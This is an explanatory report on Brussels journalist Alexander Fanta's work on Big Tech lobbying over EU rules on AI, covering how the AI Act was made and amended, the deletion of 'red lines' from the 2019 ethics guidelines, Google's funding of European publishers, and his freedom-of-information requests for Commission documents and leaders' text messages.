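# Alexander Fanta's reporting on Big Tech lobbying and the EU AI Act

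## Who is Alexander Fanta, and what was at stake in the AI Act?

Alexander Fanta is an investigative journalist in Brussels who reports on technology companies and their lobbying of the European Union. He works for the newsroom Follow the Money and specialises in the EU's freedom-of-information law, which lets people request internal documents, such as emails and meeting minutes, from EU institutions. He was already covering lobbying by large technology companies when the EU negotiated the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, between 2021 and 2024.

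Fanta spent his early career in Vienna. He was a staff writer at the Austrian Press Agency from 2011 to 2017, where his beat included the United Nations and the OSCE, an intergovernmental security organisation, according to his profile at the European Journalism Observatory. He also worked at the Vienna newspaper Der Standard, according to the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *Alexander Fanta*. He worked on an automated-journalism project for the Swiss newspaper NZZ and held a Google-funded fellowship in digital news at the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism in Oxford. He later co-wrote *Google, the media patron*, a 2020 study of Google's funding of the press, according to Nieman Reports' *Alexander Fanta*.

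He then became EU correspondent of netzpolitik.org, a German news site on digital civil rights. A biography from that period, the European Review of Books' *Alexander Fanta*, describes him as following the "paper trail" of Big Tech lobbying in Brussels. By June 2024 he had moved to Follow the Money. *The EU is quiet-quitting Freedom of Information* (2024), the programme entry for a session that month at the investigative journalism conference Dataharvest, also lists him as a member of the International Advisory Board of Access Info Europe, which campaigns for public access to official documents. His 2025 Dataharvest speaker profile mentions his part in an international investigation of corruption allegations against the Chinese company Huawei, and his complaint over Commission President Ursula von der Leyen's text messages. In November 2025, a post on Europe's dependence on American technology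 still presented him as a Follow the Money journalist (Follow the Money, 2025).

### How the EU made the AI Act, and whom a lobbyist would approach

Three institutions handle an EU law, and the people worth lobbying depend on which institution has the draft. The European Commission, the EU's executive, writes the first version. It published its AI proposal on 21 April 2021, so a company that wanted to shape that version had to reach the officials drafting it, or the commissioners' advisers, before then.

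The proposal graded AI systems by the risk their use posed. It would ban a few uses, regulate "high-risk" ones closely and require some openness about others. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) traces this design to product-safety law and to the aim of a single European market for AI. Civil-society groups and some academics objected that the proposal gave too little attention to fundamental rights.

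The Council of the EU and the European Parliament then each worked out a position. The Council represents the member states' governments, so lobbyists there approach national ministries and their diplomats in Brussels. The country holding the Council's six-month presidency is especially important to them because its diplomats chair the talks. Governments agreed their common position on the AI Act in December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

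Parliament took longer and had time to react. The obvious contact there is the rapporteur, who steers a text through committee, followed by the members negotiating for the other political groups and by their staff. Staff can know a file in great detail. Gstrein and colleagues base their account of Parliament's aims in 2023 partly on Kai Zenner, head of office for the Christian Democrat member Axel Voss.

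On 14 June 2023 Parliament adopted the first version of the law to take full account of general-purpose AI, models with many different uses, such as those behind ChatGPT. This version defined "foundation models", as such models were often called at the time, and proposed that their makers identify risks, test the models and document them. It also gave more weight to fundamental rights.

The hardest bargaining came in the trilogue, the closed negotiations in which Parliament, Council and Commission settle a final text. Few outsiders see the current draft at this stage. Lobbyists without access to the negotiators can still try to influence a national government, because a few large countries together can block a text in the Council. France, Germany, Italy and Spain were among the governments that challenged Parliament's approach in autumn 2023, and general-purpose AI was one of the most controversial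 points. The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023, after a 36-hour session.

The European Parliament approved the AI Act on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. The member states approved it on 21 May, and the EU published the law on 12 July.

Even then, the Act left much of the detail to technical standards and to a Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to compliance for providers of general-purpose AI. The AI Office, the Commission's unit for supervising these providers, could invite all of them to help draw up the code, while civil society, academics and other companies could "support the process". The Commission can also change the computing threshold that triggers the strictest duties. For a company with a stake in these details, the AI Office therefore became at least as useful a contact as a member of Parliament.

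### One credit-scoring tool, two sets of duties

General-purpose models are hard to fit into a law that classifies AI by its use, because the same model can draft a letter or assess a borrower's credit. Legislators had to decide how much responsibility to put on the company that develops the model and how much on the company that builds something with it.

If a bank builds a credit-scoring tool on another company's model, the developer can argue that it cannot foresee every use, and that the bank chose this one, knows its customers and decides who gets a loan. The bank can reply that it did not train the model and may be unable to find or fix a bias that arose in training. Parliament leaned towards the bank's side. According to Zenner, it wanted problems such as language biases addressed early in development, whatever the final application. Model developers also have a commercial interest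 in placing duties on their customers, because those duties cost developers little directly, while duties on the model apply whoever the customer is.

The final law classifies AI tools used in lending by what they do. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists credit scoring that can deny someone a loan among the high-risk uses. The Commission's *Essential Services* guidance classes a system that turns a person's income and payment behaviour into a score for a mortgage decision as high-risk. It places outside this category a chatbot that only helps the applicant with the form and software that only values the property offered as collateral.

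Our bank's tool produces a score, so the bank carries the high-risk duties. It is the system's "provider" under the Act because it developed the system and uses it under its own name. A bank that adapts a finished chatbot for credit scoring also becomes a provider, with the same duties, under the European Commission's *Article 25*, because it has changed the product's intended purpose. CDBF, a Swiss site on banking and financial law, gives the nearly identical example of a Swiss bank that uses a general-purpose chatbot to rate a person living in the EU.

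Under the amended text, marked up in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the bank, as the tool's provider, must manage risks, run a quality system, keep technical documentation for ten years and correct or withdraw a system that breaks the rules. Complying with existing financial-services rules on internal governance covers most of the quality system. As the tool's user, or "deployer", the bank must also assign competent people to oversee it and tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system on them. Before first use, it must assess the effects on fundamental rights and send the results to the supervisory authority.

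The developer's duties mostly concern information. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, every provider of a general-purpose model must:

- keep technical documentation and give it to the authorities on request;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own obligations;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
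- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training.

Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence and make its parameters public are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses "systemic risk". The law presumes such a risk if training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The developer must then notify the Commission, test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, the threshold is under review.

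The basic duties don't require the developer to check whether its model rates borrowers fairly. The bank must do that, and it depends on the developer for some of the information it needs. Article 25 is meant to help the bank get that information. A company that supplies a model for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information, technical access and other help it will give. If a bank has repurposed a finished product, the original supplier must hand over documentation, disclose known failure modes and allow targeted access for testing.

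That last duty does not apply if the supplier has clearly specified that nobody is to turn its product into a high-risk system, which a chatbot company could probably do with a sentence in its terms of use. This large exception does not cover the written agreement or the information duties in Article 53, so a bank that builds on the model openly is better placed than one that quietly repurposes a chatbot.

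Adapting a model to the bank's own data would not usually change this division. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, companies that fine-tune a general-purpose model take on a model provider's obligations only in exceptional cases. On balance, the developer has lighter obligations than the bank for this tool, but heavier ones than it would have had under the 2021 proposal, which had no chapter on general-purpose models.

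### Where the law stands in December 2026

The developer's duties have applied since August 2025, but the bank's high-risk duties will not start until December 2027 because the Digital Omnibus on AI delayed them. The Commission proposed this set of amendments on 19 November 2025 as part of a wider package to simplify EU digital law.

The amendments went through the same institutions as the original Act, but much faster. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* names Parliament's two lead negotiators as Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right EPP group, and Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the liberal Renew group. In early May 2026, they reached a deal with Cyprus, which then held the Council presidency. The member states' ambassadors approved it on 13 May, as Agence Europe's *EU ambassadors approve provisional agreement on AI Omnibus package* (2026) reported. Governments formally adopted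 the amendments on 29 June, the date on the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026). The changes took effect on 27 July, six days before the original high-risk rules were due to start.

The resulting timetable, drawn mainly from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing as updated in October 2026, is as follows.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on eight practices, including social scoring |
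| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose AI providers, without fines |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules; enforcement against general-purpose AI providers |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for stand-alone systems, including credit scoring |
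| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

Article 25 is in the chapter on high-risk systems, so the developer's duty to help the bank also appears to be delayed until December 2027, but the information duties in Article 53 apply earlier.

One official reason for the delay is that the technical standards were not ready. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write them, but the two bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026. The Commission has not yet requested standards for general-purpose models and points companies to the Code of Practice. Following the code is a recognised way to demonstrate compliance, but it does not bring the legal presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard would.

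Opinions differ on how much the Omnibus changed beyond the dates. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU only gained time. She thinks the Act still demands too much of high-risk systems, so she is not defending the original timetable. The law firm White & Case similarly concludes in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) that companies have more time but not materially less work.

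That seems right for the bank, with small exceptions. The bank may now reuse parts of its data-protection assessment in the fundamental-rights assessment. The Omnibus also widened the AI Office's supervision of systems whose developer also built the underlying model, but the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) announcement lists financial institutions among the areas where national authorities remain in charge.

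The rest of the November 2025 package has moved more slowly. It would amend the GDPR, the EU's main data-protection law, along with rules on electronic privacy, cybersecurity and access to data. Parliament and the Council were still negotiating those changes in the summer of 2026.

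## What has Fanta published on tech lobbying and AI rules?

Fanta's most direct report on lobbying over AI rules, published in 2019, describes how industry representatives weakened the EU's ethics guidelines for AI. The Commission proposed the AI Act two years later. On the Act itself, he interviewed campaigners about industry influence and reported on the side jobs of a member of Parliament who worked on the law. No known article under his byline covers what Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta or their trade associations asked for in the Act. One may exist, most likely at Follow the Money, where he covers tech lobbying.

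Fanta worked at netzpolitik.org from 2018 to 2023. In the winter of 2021–22 he wrote mostly about platforms, data protection and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services, according to the site's archive of his articles. In his last months there, much of his work was about spyware, data protection and the planned digital euro. None of his headlines from either period is about companies lobbying on the AI Act. This may be partly because he left around the start of September 2023, shortly before the Act's most contested months, when several governments challenged Parliament's plans for general-purpose AI.

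### How "red lines" disappeared from the EU's ethics guidelines

Before proposing a law, the Commission asked a group of 52 experts to write ethics guidelines for "trustworthy" AI. The group worked on them for more than nine months and published them in April 2019. Fanta and his colleague Chris Köver interviewed members about how the group wrote the guidelines. Their article appeared in German on netzpolitik.org, and the research organisation AlgorithmWatch published an English translation.

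The main source in Köver and Fanta's *No red lines* is Thomas Metzinger, an ethics researcher at the University of Mainz. He and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, initially had the job of defining "red lines", things nobody in Europe should do with AI. They held several workshops, and their list included research on autonomous weapons, scoring citizens as in China, automatically identifying people by facial recognition, and AI systems that operate in disguise.

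According to Metzinger, the group's many industry representatives then pushed to remove the term from the whole document. The final version contains neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable". It refers to "concerns" and "tensions" between ethical principles, and asks developers to weigh these and document their compromises.

Companies such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM supplied 23 of the 52 experts. Lobbying associations brought the industry total to 26, half of the group. The group had only four ethics experts and no academic expert on data protection. It also included ten organisations working on consumer protection and civil rights. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, also a member, told the two reporters that the software company SAP was in effect represented three times, by its own AI expert, by the association Digitaleurope, and by the group's chairman, who sat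 on SAP's supervisory board.

Pachl also said that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of Digitaleurope, had made sure that the text portrayed AI favourably and that the term "red lines" was removed. Digitaleurope's members included Google, Facebook, Apple, Amazon and Microsoft. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment.

Academics rather than industry prompted at least one deletion. Metzinger and others had written a section on long-term risks, such as AI systems that become independent of people or develop consciousness. Köver and Fanta report that the academics Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi threatened to leave the group if the section stayed. The group reduced it to a footnote recording the disagreement.

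Anyone can check that the two terms are missing from the published guidelines. It is harder to establish who removed them, because Metzinger and Pachl had both lost the argument and Digitaleurope gave no account of its own. But Metzinger and Pachl were both present, came from different organisations, and agreed on what had happened. Häggström (2019), a Swedish mathematician who had worked with Metzinger on passages left out of the final text, shared his disappointment, but he was an ally and his account adds little evidence about who deleted the terms.

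The article also explains why a company might care about the wording of a non-binding document. Metzinger accused companies of "ethics washing", by which he meant taking part in a long debate about ethics to postpone or prevent legislation. The group was also supposed to recommend actual rules, but it had interrupted that discussion the previous November for fear of finishing the guidelines late. Digitaleurope saw little need for stricter laws, so the delay suited it. Pachl and Bonefeld-Dahl were to be jointly responsible for drafting the recommendations when the work resumed, and Pachl expected it to be difficult.

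The German trade association Bitkom (2019), a member of Digitaleurope, welcomed the guidelines on the day they appeared and wanted them to be a basis for all companies that develop or use AI in Europe. This fits Metzinger's view that voluntary principles were comfortable for industry, but Bitkom may also have welcomed the guidelines because it thought they were good.

At least one of the red lines deleted in 2019 later became law, as the AI Act has banned social scoring since February 2025. This suggests that the deletion did little more than delay that ban.

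The episode is an unusual case of lobbying because the industry representatives belonged to the group that wrote the text and didn't have to ask for a meeting. A list of the Commission's meetings with lobbyists would therefore have missed most of what Köver and Fanta found, so interviews were the better tool. Fanta also wrote for the first issue of the European Review of Books. Its phrase about a "paper trail" fits his work with EU documents better than it fits this article.

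### An interview, a conflict of interest and a liability proposal

Fanta asked two campaigners about corporate influence on the AI Act in October 2021, six months after the Commission published its proposal. The podcast by Fanta, Köver and Dinges, *Ambitionierter Aufschlag für die Regulierung Künstlicher Intelligenz*, was prompted by a European Parliament resolution on police use of AI. The resolution opposed predictive policing, which uses data to forecast crimes or offenders, and called for a ban on biometric mass surveillance, such as facial recognition in public spaces.

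The podcast's headline and introduction misleadingly call this resolution the AI Act. Fanta explained on air that the vote had no legal effect, although he expected it to shape later decisions. He said Parliament would settle its position on the actual regulation some months later.

His guests were Sarah Chander and Ella Jakubowska of European Digital Rights, a group that campaigns for civil liberties online. Fanta asked whether industry groups had greatly influenced the Commission's draft, and Chander thought they had. She cited Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that investigates lobbying, on how much large technology companies spend in Brussels and how many meetings they get with the Commission, neither of which civil society could match. She also recognized industry's arguments in the language around the Act, especially the constant warnings that strict rules would stunt innovation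 and leave Europe behind China.

This account of influence is plausible but general. Spending and meeting counts show that companies had better access than their critics, but not which company asked for which clause or whether the Commission would have written the clause anyway. The Commission had its own reasons to worry about innovation, since it wanted a single European market for AI. Tracing the companies' influence further would require their position papers, the minutes of their meetings and successive drafts of the law. Fanta did request the records of a Google meeting with Commission Vice-President Věra Jourová on 22 February 2021, two months before the AI proposal, but he did not mention AI in his request.

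He then suggested that European companies now felt they had to follow the lead of American ones, and asked whether some member states were putting innovation ahead of human rights. Jakubowska replied that industry influence was in some ways even stronger in national capitals, and often harder to see from Brussels. Two years later, several governments resisted Parliament's rules for general-purpose AI, which at least partly bore out her concern, though the podcast doesn't show who had persuaded them.

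Jakubowska called the Commission's task "incredibly difficult" and credited it with the world's first comprehensive proposal for an AI law. But she objected to the product-safety model, which she thought was a poor fit for technology that can change people's relations with the state. Fanta also asked whether journalists could follow EU lawmaking better. She agreed that they could help, and said that many people do not know that the EU has several institutions.

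In mid-2023 Fanta reported that Axel Voss, the Christian Democrat whose office Kai Zenner ran, wrote digital laws while advising the digital industry on the side. According to netzpolitik.org's summary, the jobs gave reason to suspect conflicts of interest, and transparency organisations wanted an end to the practice. Voss was a "shadow rapporteur" on the AI Act, according to Parltrack's *5 Shadow reports of Axel VOSS*, meaning he followed the law for his political group and helped negotiate Parliament's version.

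Such a side job matters even if nobody asks for a favour, because a legislator may hesitate to upset a source of income. But it is evidence only of a possible motive. Showing that it affected the AI Act would require connecting a client's interest to an amendment Voss tabled or a position he took, and ruling out that he already held that view. The last step would be hard because Voss was a conservative with business-friendly voters.

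Fanta's other known piece on AI rules, from 2022, covered a European Commission proposal to clarify who pays when an AI system causes damage. It had no apparent lobbying angle. netzpolitik.org introduced the article with a self-driving car that crashes and a delivery drone that flies into a window. Victims may be unable to show how an opaque system went wrong. The Commission's *Fragen und Antworten* (2022) describes a "presumption of causality" that would spare them from explaining in detail how a particular fault or omission led to the damage. The AI Act sets requirements for companies to follow before harm occurs, whereas these rules would have made it easier to sue afterwards, so companies that build or use AI had money at stake in both.

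### *Google, the media patron*

Fanta's longest work on a technology company's influence is *Google, the media patron* (Fanta and Dachwitz, 2020), a 124-page study that is not about AI law. It examines why Google gave large sums to European news organisations and how the money changed the company's relations with them. Fanta wrote it with Ingo Dachwitz, a colleague at netzpolitik.org. The Otto Brenner Foundation, the research foundation of the German metalworkers' union IG Metall, published it in October 2020 in cooperation with the German Trade Union Confederation.

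Fanta told the Otto Brenner Foundation (2020) that he first came across the subject in 2017, while he was himself on a Google-funded fellowship in Oxford. As journalists, he and Dachwitz had instinctively asked, "why are they doing this".

Their answer begins in France, where publishers wanted a "Google tax" on digital advertising and the government was pressuring the company. In 2013 Google set up a €60 million fund for innovation projects at French publishers. DataEthics.eu's *Taming the Watchdog?* recounts that Google's managers later described the political pressure as a "wake-up call". The French fund became the model for the Digital News Initiative, which Google launched across Europe in 2015. Its core was a €150 million innovation fund that ran until 2019, according to the study's abstract. The two funds total €210 million, in line with the study's headline figure of more than €200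 million since 2013.

Fanta and Dachwitz analysed data on 645 projects and interviewed 25 German media executives and journalists who cover digital media, all of them anonymously. If the 645 projects account for nearly all of the €150 million fund, the average grant was about €230,000. Some were much larger. The European Journalism Observatory's *The Publisher's Patron*, an earlier analysis of the same initiative, cites a €706,000 grant for a project by the British news agency Press Association and a start-up to automate local news.

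That earlier analysis also found that much of the money went to established media, and that four in ten projects dealt with automation or data journalism. The netzpolitik.org series on the study reached a similar conclusion for Germany and called the programme a problem for media diversity. A grant that helps a large publisher modernise can leave its smaller competitors further behind, even if Google does not intend this.

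When a company meets an official, it typically asks for something, such as a weaker clause, and an agenda, email or minutes may record the request. A grant to a publisher can bring influence without any request. Publishers have their own lobbyists and would otherwise have good reason to press for rules against Google. They also employ the journalists who report on Google. The company may benefit if a publisher becomes a little more reluctant to fight, or if publishers stop acting together.

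The second effect is easier to see in News Showcase, Google's later licensing programme, which pays publishers for content. In the same series, netzpolitik.org described it as a strategy of divide and rule. An individual publisher could hardly refuse the money, but each one that accepted, even without acting corruptly, weakened the industry's position in its wider dispute with Google over payment.

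The study also covers conferences, training and fellowships, which put Google on young journalists' CVs. The foundation's summary raises the question of whether such close ties could weaken reporting on the company's handling of data, its treatment of protesting employees or its links with the US military.

Google said it wanted to support journalism through an economic crisis and encourage digital innovation, according to Butzek, who reported on the study for a German publication. It is unclear whether Google answered the study's specific findings. Its explanation could be true but incomplete, since the same money can pay for a useful newsroom tool and make a political opponent friendlier. The best evidence for the political motive comes from France, where the fund followed a threat of taxation and Google's own managers acknowledged the pressure.

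The evidence on the grants' effects is weaker. Grant data show who received money, and interviews show how people in the industry thought about it, but neither can easily establish what a newspaper would have printed, or what its publisher would have lobbied for, without the grant. The money also did not end publishers' conflict with Google. Fanta reported in 2023 that the German press had been fighting the company for more than a decade over payment for its content. By then, publishers elsewhere were collecting millions in licence fees while little reached Germany, and netzpolitik.org described journalists as the main losers. Grants may have contributed to that weak result, but differences in law or bargaining power could also explain it.

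Fanta continued to report on Google after the study. In early 2022 he reported that Google would keep News Showcase content out of its general search results in Germany, a concession meant to satisfy the competition authority. Later that year he published an analysis of thousands of results from Google News, which Google had promoted as trustworthy. The results included Chinese state propaganda and right-wing blogs known for false reports, alongside reputable sources.

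By 2023, Fanta's emphasis had moved from gifts to dependence. Dachwitz and Fanta (2023) wrote in *Presse und Plattformen* about how journalism had come to rely on platforms, under a title that translates as "nothing works without Google". His November 2025 explainer for Follow the Money used an outage at Amazon's cloud service and a data breach at the company Zivver to show how much the EU relies on American technology. A government that relies on a company's servers may find it harder to regulate that company, even without lobbying.

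## How does he obtain lobbying records, and what can they prove?

Fanta obtains many of his records under Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's freedom-of-information law. It covers paper and electronic documents that the Commission, Parliament or Council has written or received. Any EU citizen or resident has the same right to request them, though Fanta has a lot of experience doing so.

### From a meeting entry to an appeal

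A requester must first learn that a meeting took place. The Transparency Register, the EU's public list of lobbying organisations, shows who lobbies and how much they say they spend. The Commission also publishes lists of its meetings with lobbyists. The Commission extended the register's rules to senior officials from January 2025, according to Press Club Brussels' *We Are Kyiv Press Club EU Journalism Initiative Mulls Brussels Transparency Challenges*. Lobbyists must now register before they meet these officials, and the Commission should publish the details and minutes.

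An entry in the public lists of meetings usually names the company, the date and the topic. Olivier Hoedeman of Corporate Europe Observatory copied a series of such entries, including a meeting with IBM on artificial intelligence, into a request to the Commission's justice department and asked for all related documents. Vranken, in *Meetings on the AI Act*, instead named three units of the Commission's digital department, DG Connect, and asked for everything on their meetings with outsiders about the Act. Such a request can reveal meetings that are missing from the public lists.

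A request for minutes alone would miss emails and briefings, but a very broad request gives officials a reason to negotiate. *Secrecy Tracker*, by Maggiore, Schumann and colleagues, describes a request by the newsroom Investigate Europe about six meetings between a large technology company and the Commission. DG Connect counted about 50 documents and offered at most 15 as a "fair solution". Other journalists had faced the same limit, but the Commission denied having a general cap.

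Officials have 15 working days from registering a request to answer it. In exceptional cases, such as a request for a very large number of documents, they can take 15 more. They may black out or withhold material to protect, for example, privacy, international relations or a company's commercial interests. A strong public interest in disclosure can override the commercial exception.

If officials refuse, the requester has 15 working days to file a confirmatory application, which asks the institution to review its decision. The requester can also apply if the institution misses its deadline to reply. By law the review should take at most 30 working days, but the Commission's average in 2024 was 93, according to *The EU's new norm* (Fanta, Sánchez Nicolás and Hansens, 2026).

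A requester who is still dissatisfied can complain to the European Ombudsman or sue in the EU's General Court. The Ombudsman can inspect the withheld papers, but her recommendations aren't binding. The International Ombudsman Institute's *Ombudsman regrets Commission approach to access to documents request* reported that the Commission rejected an Ombudsman recommendation on four documents about its meetings with Thorn, which sells tools for detecting child abuse material. The court can annul a refusal but cannot order the Commission to release a document.

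### Meta, Amazon and Apple at the trade department

On 19 February 2026, Fanta (2026) asked the Commission's trade department about four meetings with technology companies that Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič or his cabinet (his personal office) had listed. The request concerned trade, not the AI Act. Fanta noted that the Commission already published minutes, and asked for any other related documents, such as internal reports and the emails arranging the meetings.

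The department registered the request the same day, which set a deadline of 12 March. On that date it extended the deadline to 7 April because it had to consult other departments that held some of the documents. It eventually sent ten documents with an apology for the delay, then sent a corrected reply.

| Meeting | Documents released |
|---|---|
| Meta, 19 September 2025 | Meeting request; cancellation "at Commissioner level"; minutes |
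| Amazon, 16 October 2025 | Meeting request; minutes |
| Apple, Davos, 21 January 2026 | Meeting request; minutes; briefing for a meeting with Apple's chief executive |
| Amazon, Davos, 21 January 2026 | Meeting request; cancellation "at Commissioner level" |

Only three of the ten documents are minutes. The others can show who asked for a meeting, what the company wanted to discuss and how officials prepared. The cancellations also help establish which meetings took place. Šefčovič apparently dropped out of the Meta meeting, but his staff probably went ahead without him, since minutes exist. There are no minutes for the Amazon meeting in Davos, so it may not have happened at all, though someone counting entries in a public list could easily have included it.

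The file names also include registration numbers. Apple's meeting request has a higher number than the minutes of the meeting that followed, so officials probably registered it after the minutes, perhaps while collecting papers for Fanta. If so, his request for documents made the Commission's own archive more complete.

### Fourteen documents about the AI Act

The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's refusal to give full public access* describes how slowly the same department handled a request about the AI Act. The complainant in case 318/2024/TM, an unnamed representative of a non-governmental organisation, asked in April 2023 for all documents on the proposed Act that the trade department had sent or received since April 2021.

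The Commission missed both the original deadline and the deadline for the review. It replied in August 2023, after the complainant had gone to the Ombudsman. It identified 14 documents, released three in full and seven with personal data blacked out, and withheld two entirely and two in part.

The Commission mainly argued that releasing the four documents could weaken the EU in trade talks, including World Trade Organization talks on electronic commerce. The complainant thought the public should know whether the EU was putting trade deals ahead of its own lawmaking. After a second complaint, the Commission released much more of the four documents in September 2024, because the EU had by then adopted the Act and finished some of the talks. The Ombudsman found no manifest error in the remaining deletions and closed the case in November.

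The Commission's reason was plausible, and the trade department was not in charge of the AI Act. But the fuller answer took 17 months. The complainant asked before Parliament had voted on its version of the law. The documents came two months after the law was published, too late to help anyone influence the vote, though they could still help a historian.

### Von der Leyen's texts with Pfizer's chief executive

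Fanta made his best-known request after *The New York Times* reported on 28 April 2021 that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had exchanged texts with Albert Bourla, the chief executive of Pfizer, while the EU was negotiating a large purchase of Covid vaccines. He asked for the messages on 4 May through AsktheEU.org, a public request website run by Access Info (2022).

The Commission sent him three documents, none of them text messages. He appealed, and on 21 July it answered that it held no such texts. He then complained to the Ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly. She found that the Commission had asked von der Leyen's cabinet to look only for documents that met its criteria for registration. Because the Commission never registered texts in practice, this search could not find any. O'Reilly asked for a proper search in January 2022. In July, the European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European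 Commission's refusal of public access to text messages* confirmed her finding of maladministration because the Commission had not said whether it had searched again or, if not, why.

In its defence, the European Commission accepted that a text message can be a document under the law. But it said it registers only documents with important, lasting information, and does not possess "ephemeral" messages because it does not keep them. Some such rule is reasonable, since no administration can archive everything. But von der Leyen and her staff decided what was important, and nobody outside could check.

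*The New York Times* and its reporter Matina Stevi, not Fanta, took the matter to court after making their own request in May 2022. In *Stevi and NYT v. European Commission* (2025), the General Court started from the rule that an institution is presumed truthful when it says it does not hold a document. A requester can overturn this presumption with relevant and consistent evidence. Stevi had her article and interview transcripts, including one in which Bourla mentioned the texts.

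The Commission therefore had to explain plausibly why it could not find the messages. It could not tell the judges where the cabinet had looked, whether anyone had searched von der Leyen's phone, or whether someone had deleted them. The court annulled the refusal on 14 May 2025.

The victory was narrow. Alberto Alemanno, a law professor, pointed out in Verfassungsblog's *Text Messages, Transparency, and the Rule of Law* (2025) that the judges relied on the general right to good administration and did not settle which messages the Commission must keep. In its *Statement by the Commission on the decision by the General Court*, the European Commission likewise stressed that the ruling left its registration policy in place. Fanta, Hansens and Sánchez Nicolás called the ruling "a small victory, perhaps, but not nothing", because the Commission could no longer just say that it had not archived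 a text.

The Commission gave a fuller explanation in a letter to the newspaper on 28 July 2025. According to Cook (2025), in *EU chief's texts to a pharma boss during pandemic were likely erased*, the Commission wrote that von der Leyen's head of cabinet, Björn Seibert, had looked at the texts in 2021 and decided that they only helped to arrange calls and were not worth keeping. She had since changed phones several times, and her office had not saved the old messages. heise online's *Pfizergate* places Seibert's check in summer 2021, after Fanta's request.

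So the texts still existed when Fanta asked for them. They may well have been as dull as Seibert thought, but he worked for the woman who had sent them, and no one else is known to have reviewed them for the Commission.

In September 2025, Fanta (2025) used the ruling to request WhatsApp messages between Commissioner Teresa Ribera and a Politico journalist. Politico had published quotes from the messages, so the Commission could hardly deny they had existed. When the Commission replied that the messages had disappeared under its security settings, he appealed and asked whether the deletion was automatic, who had configured it, and whether it happened before or after his request.

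### Macron's disappearing message

The timing of a deletion also mattered in Fanta's other big case. In late January 2024, French President Emmanuel Macron sent von der Leyen a message on the encrypted messaging app Signal about the EU's planned trade deal with the South American bloc Mercosur. The Commission registered Fanta's request for the message on 31 January and passed it to von der Leyen's cabinet two days later, but he got no answer for 15 months.

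Fanta filed a confirmatory application in May 2025. In July the Commission confirmed that Macron had written on 28 or 29 January, but said the phone had deleted the message automatically. It also said the message only repeated France's known position and had "no particular administrative or legal effect".

The Commission gave security as the main reason for automatic deletion. *Mercosur deal* (Liboreiro, 2025) reports that a spokesperson also mentioned saving space on the phone. Fanta saw a contradiction in the security argument, because the Commission's rules reserve such apps for unimportant, short-lived information, so a leak should do little damage. His objection is reasonable, although even trivial messages can show a hostile intelligence service whom a leader talks to and when.

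On 3 June 2026, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho, O'Reilly's successor, found maladministration in the Commission's handling of the request (*Recommendation on how the European Commission dealt with a request*). She could not establish whether the phone deleted the message before or after Fanta asked for it, and the Commission refused to reveal the deletion interval, again for security reasons. The Commission registered the request within three days of the message, so if the interval was longer than three days, the message was still on the phone at that point.

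The Commission argued that Fanta had left his request "dormant" by not appealing sooner. Anjinho rejected this because a missed deadline does not end an institution's duty to reply. She recommended that the Commission monitor requests sent to commissioners' offices. She also suggested that it preserve any document as soon as someone requests it, and keep messages with national leaders and ministers for a reasonable period. The Commission had until 3 September 2026 to respond.

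Both cases matter for lobbying, although neither is about technology companies. If a chief executive texts a commissioner, the exchange may not appear in a meeting list, and the message may be gone before anyone requests it.

### Where the trail is thinner

The Commission is still the easiest institution to investigate. It publishes meetings, and its officials write minutes and briefings that journalists can request. Members of the European Parliament publish meetings too, and campaigners have counted those on the AI Act, for example in Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*. Parliament also publishes amendments, so journalists can compare a member's text with a company's proposal. But a member's own notes and emails are mostly out of reach, because Parliament treats them as its documents only if the member formally tables them.

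Nielsen writes in *Secrecy Tracker* that Council officials often mark even routine papers "limite", which keeps them internal at first, but that the Council typically publishes them later. These papers can show how a government's position changed, but are less likely to show who persuaded it. Requests for records of a government's contacts with companies usually fall under national law.

Vidal and her colleague Nasir Muftić spent more than a year asking seven European governments for records of their contacts with large technology companies about AI (Vidal, 2025). Spain refused to release minutes because it considered them internal notes. Denmark said nobody had taken any. Germany's chancellery objected to the effort involved, and Ireland blacked out passages to protect companies' commercial interests. The missing records are a serious gap for the AI Act because several governments resisted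 Parliament's plans in the trilogue.

### What a meeting, a minute and a letter prove

A meeting entry proves that a company had access to officials. *2023-10-04 Google Meeting*, a request made on AsktheEU.org by someone other than Fanta, produced a record of a meeting between Google and two members of Commissioner Thierry Breton's cabinet about the AI Act and the Digital Services Act. The title and date alone show that Google could put its case to Breton's advisers two months before the political deal on the AI Act, but not what Google wanted.

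Meeting minutes can fill that gap, but they are one official's summary. The official may leave out what seemed obvious or awkward, particularly if the Commission is going to publish them. A letter or position paper is better evidence of what a company wants because it is in the company's own words, but it does not prove that anyone agreed with it or even read it.

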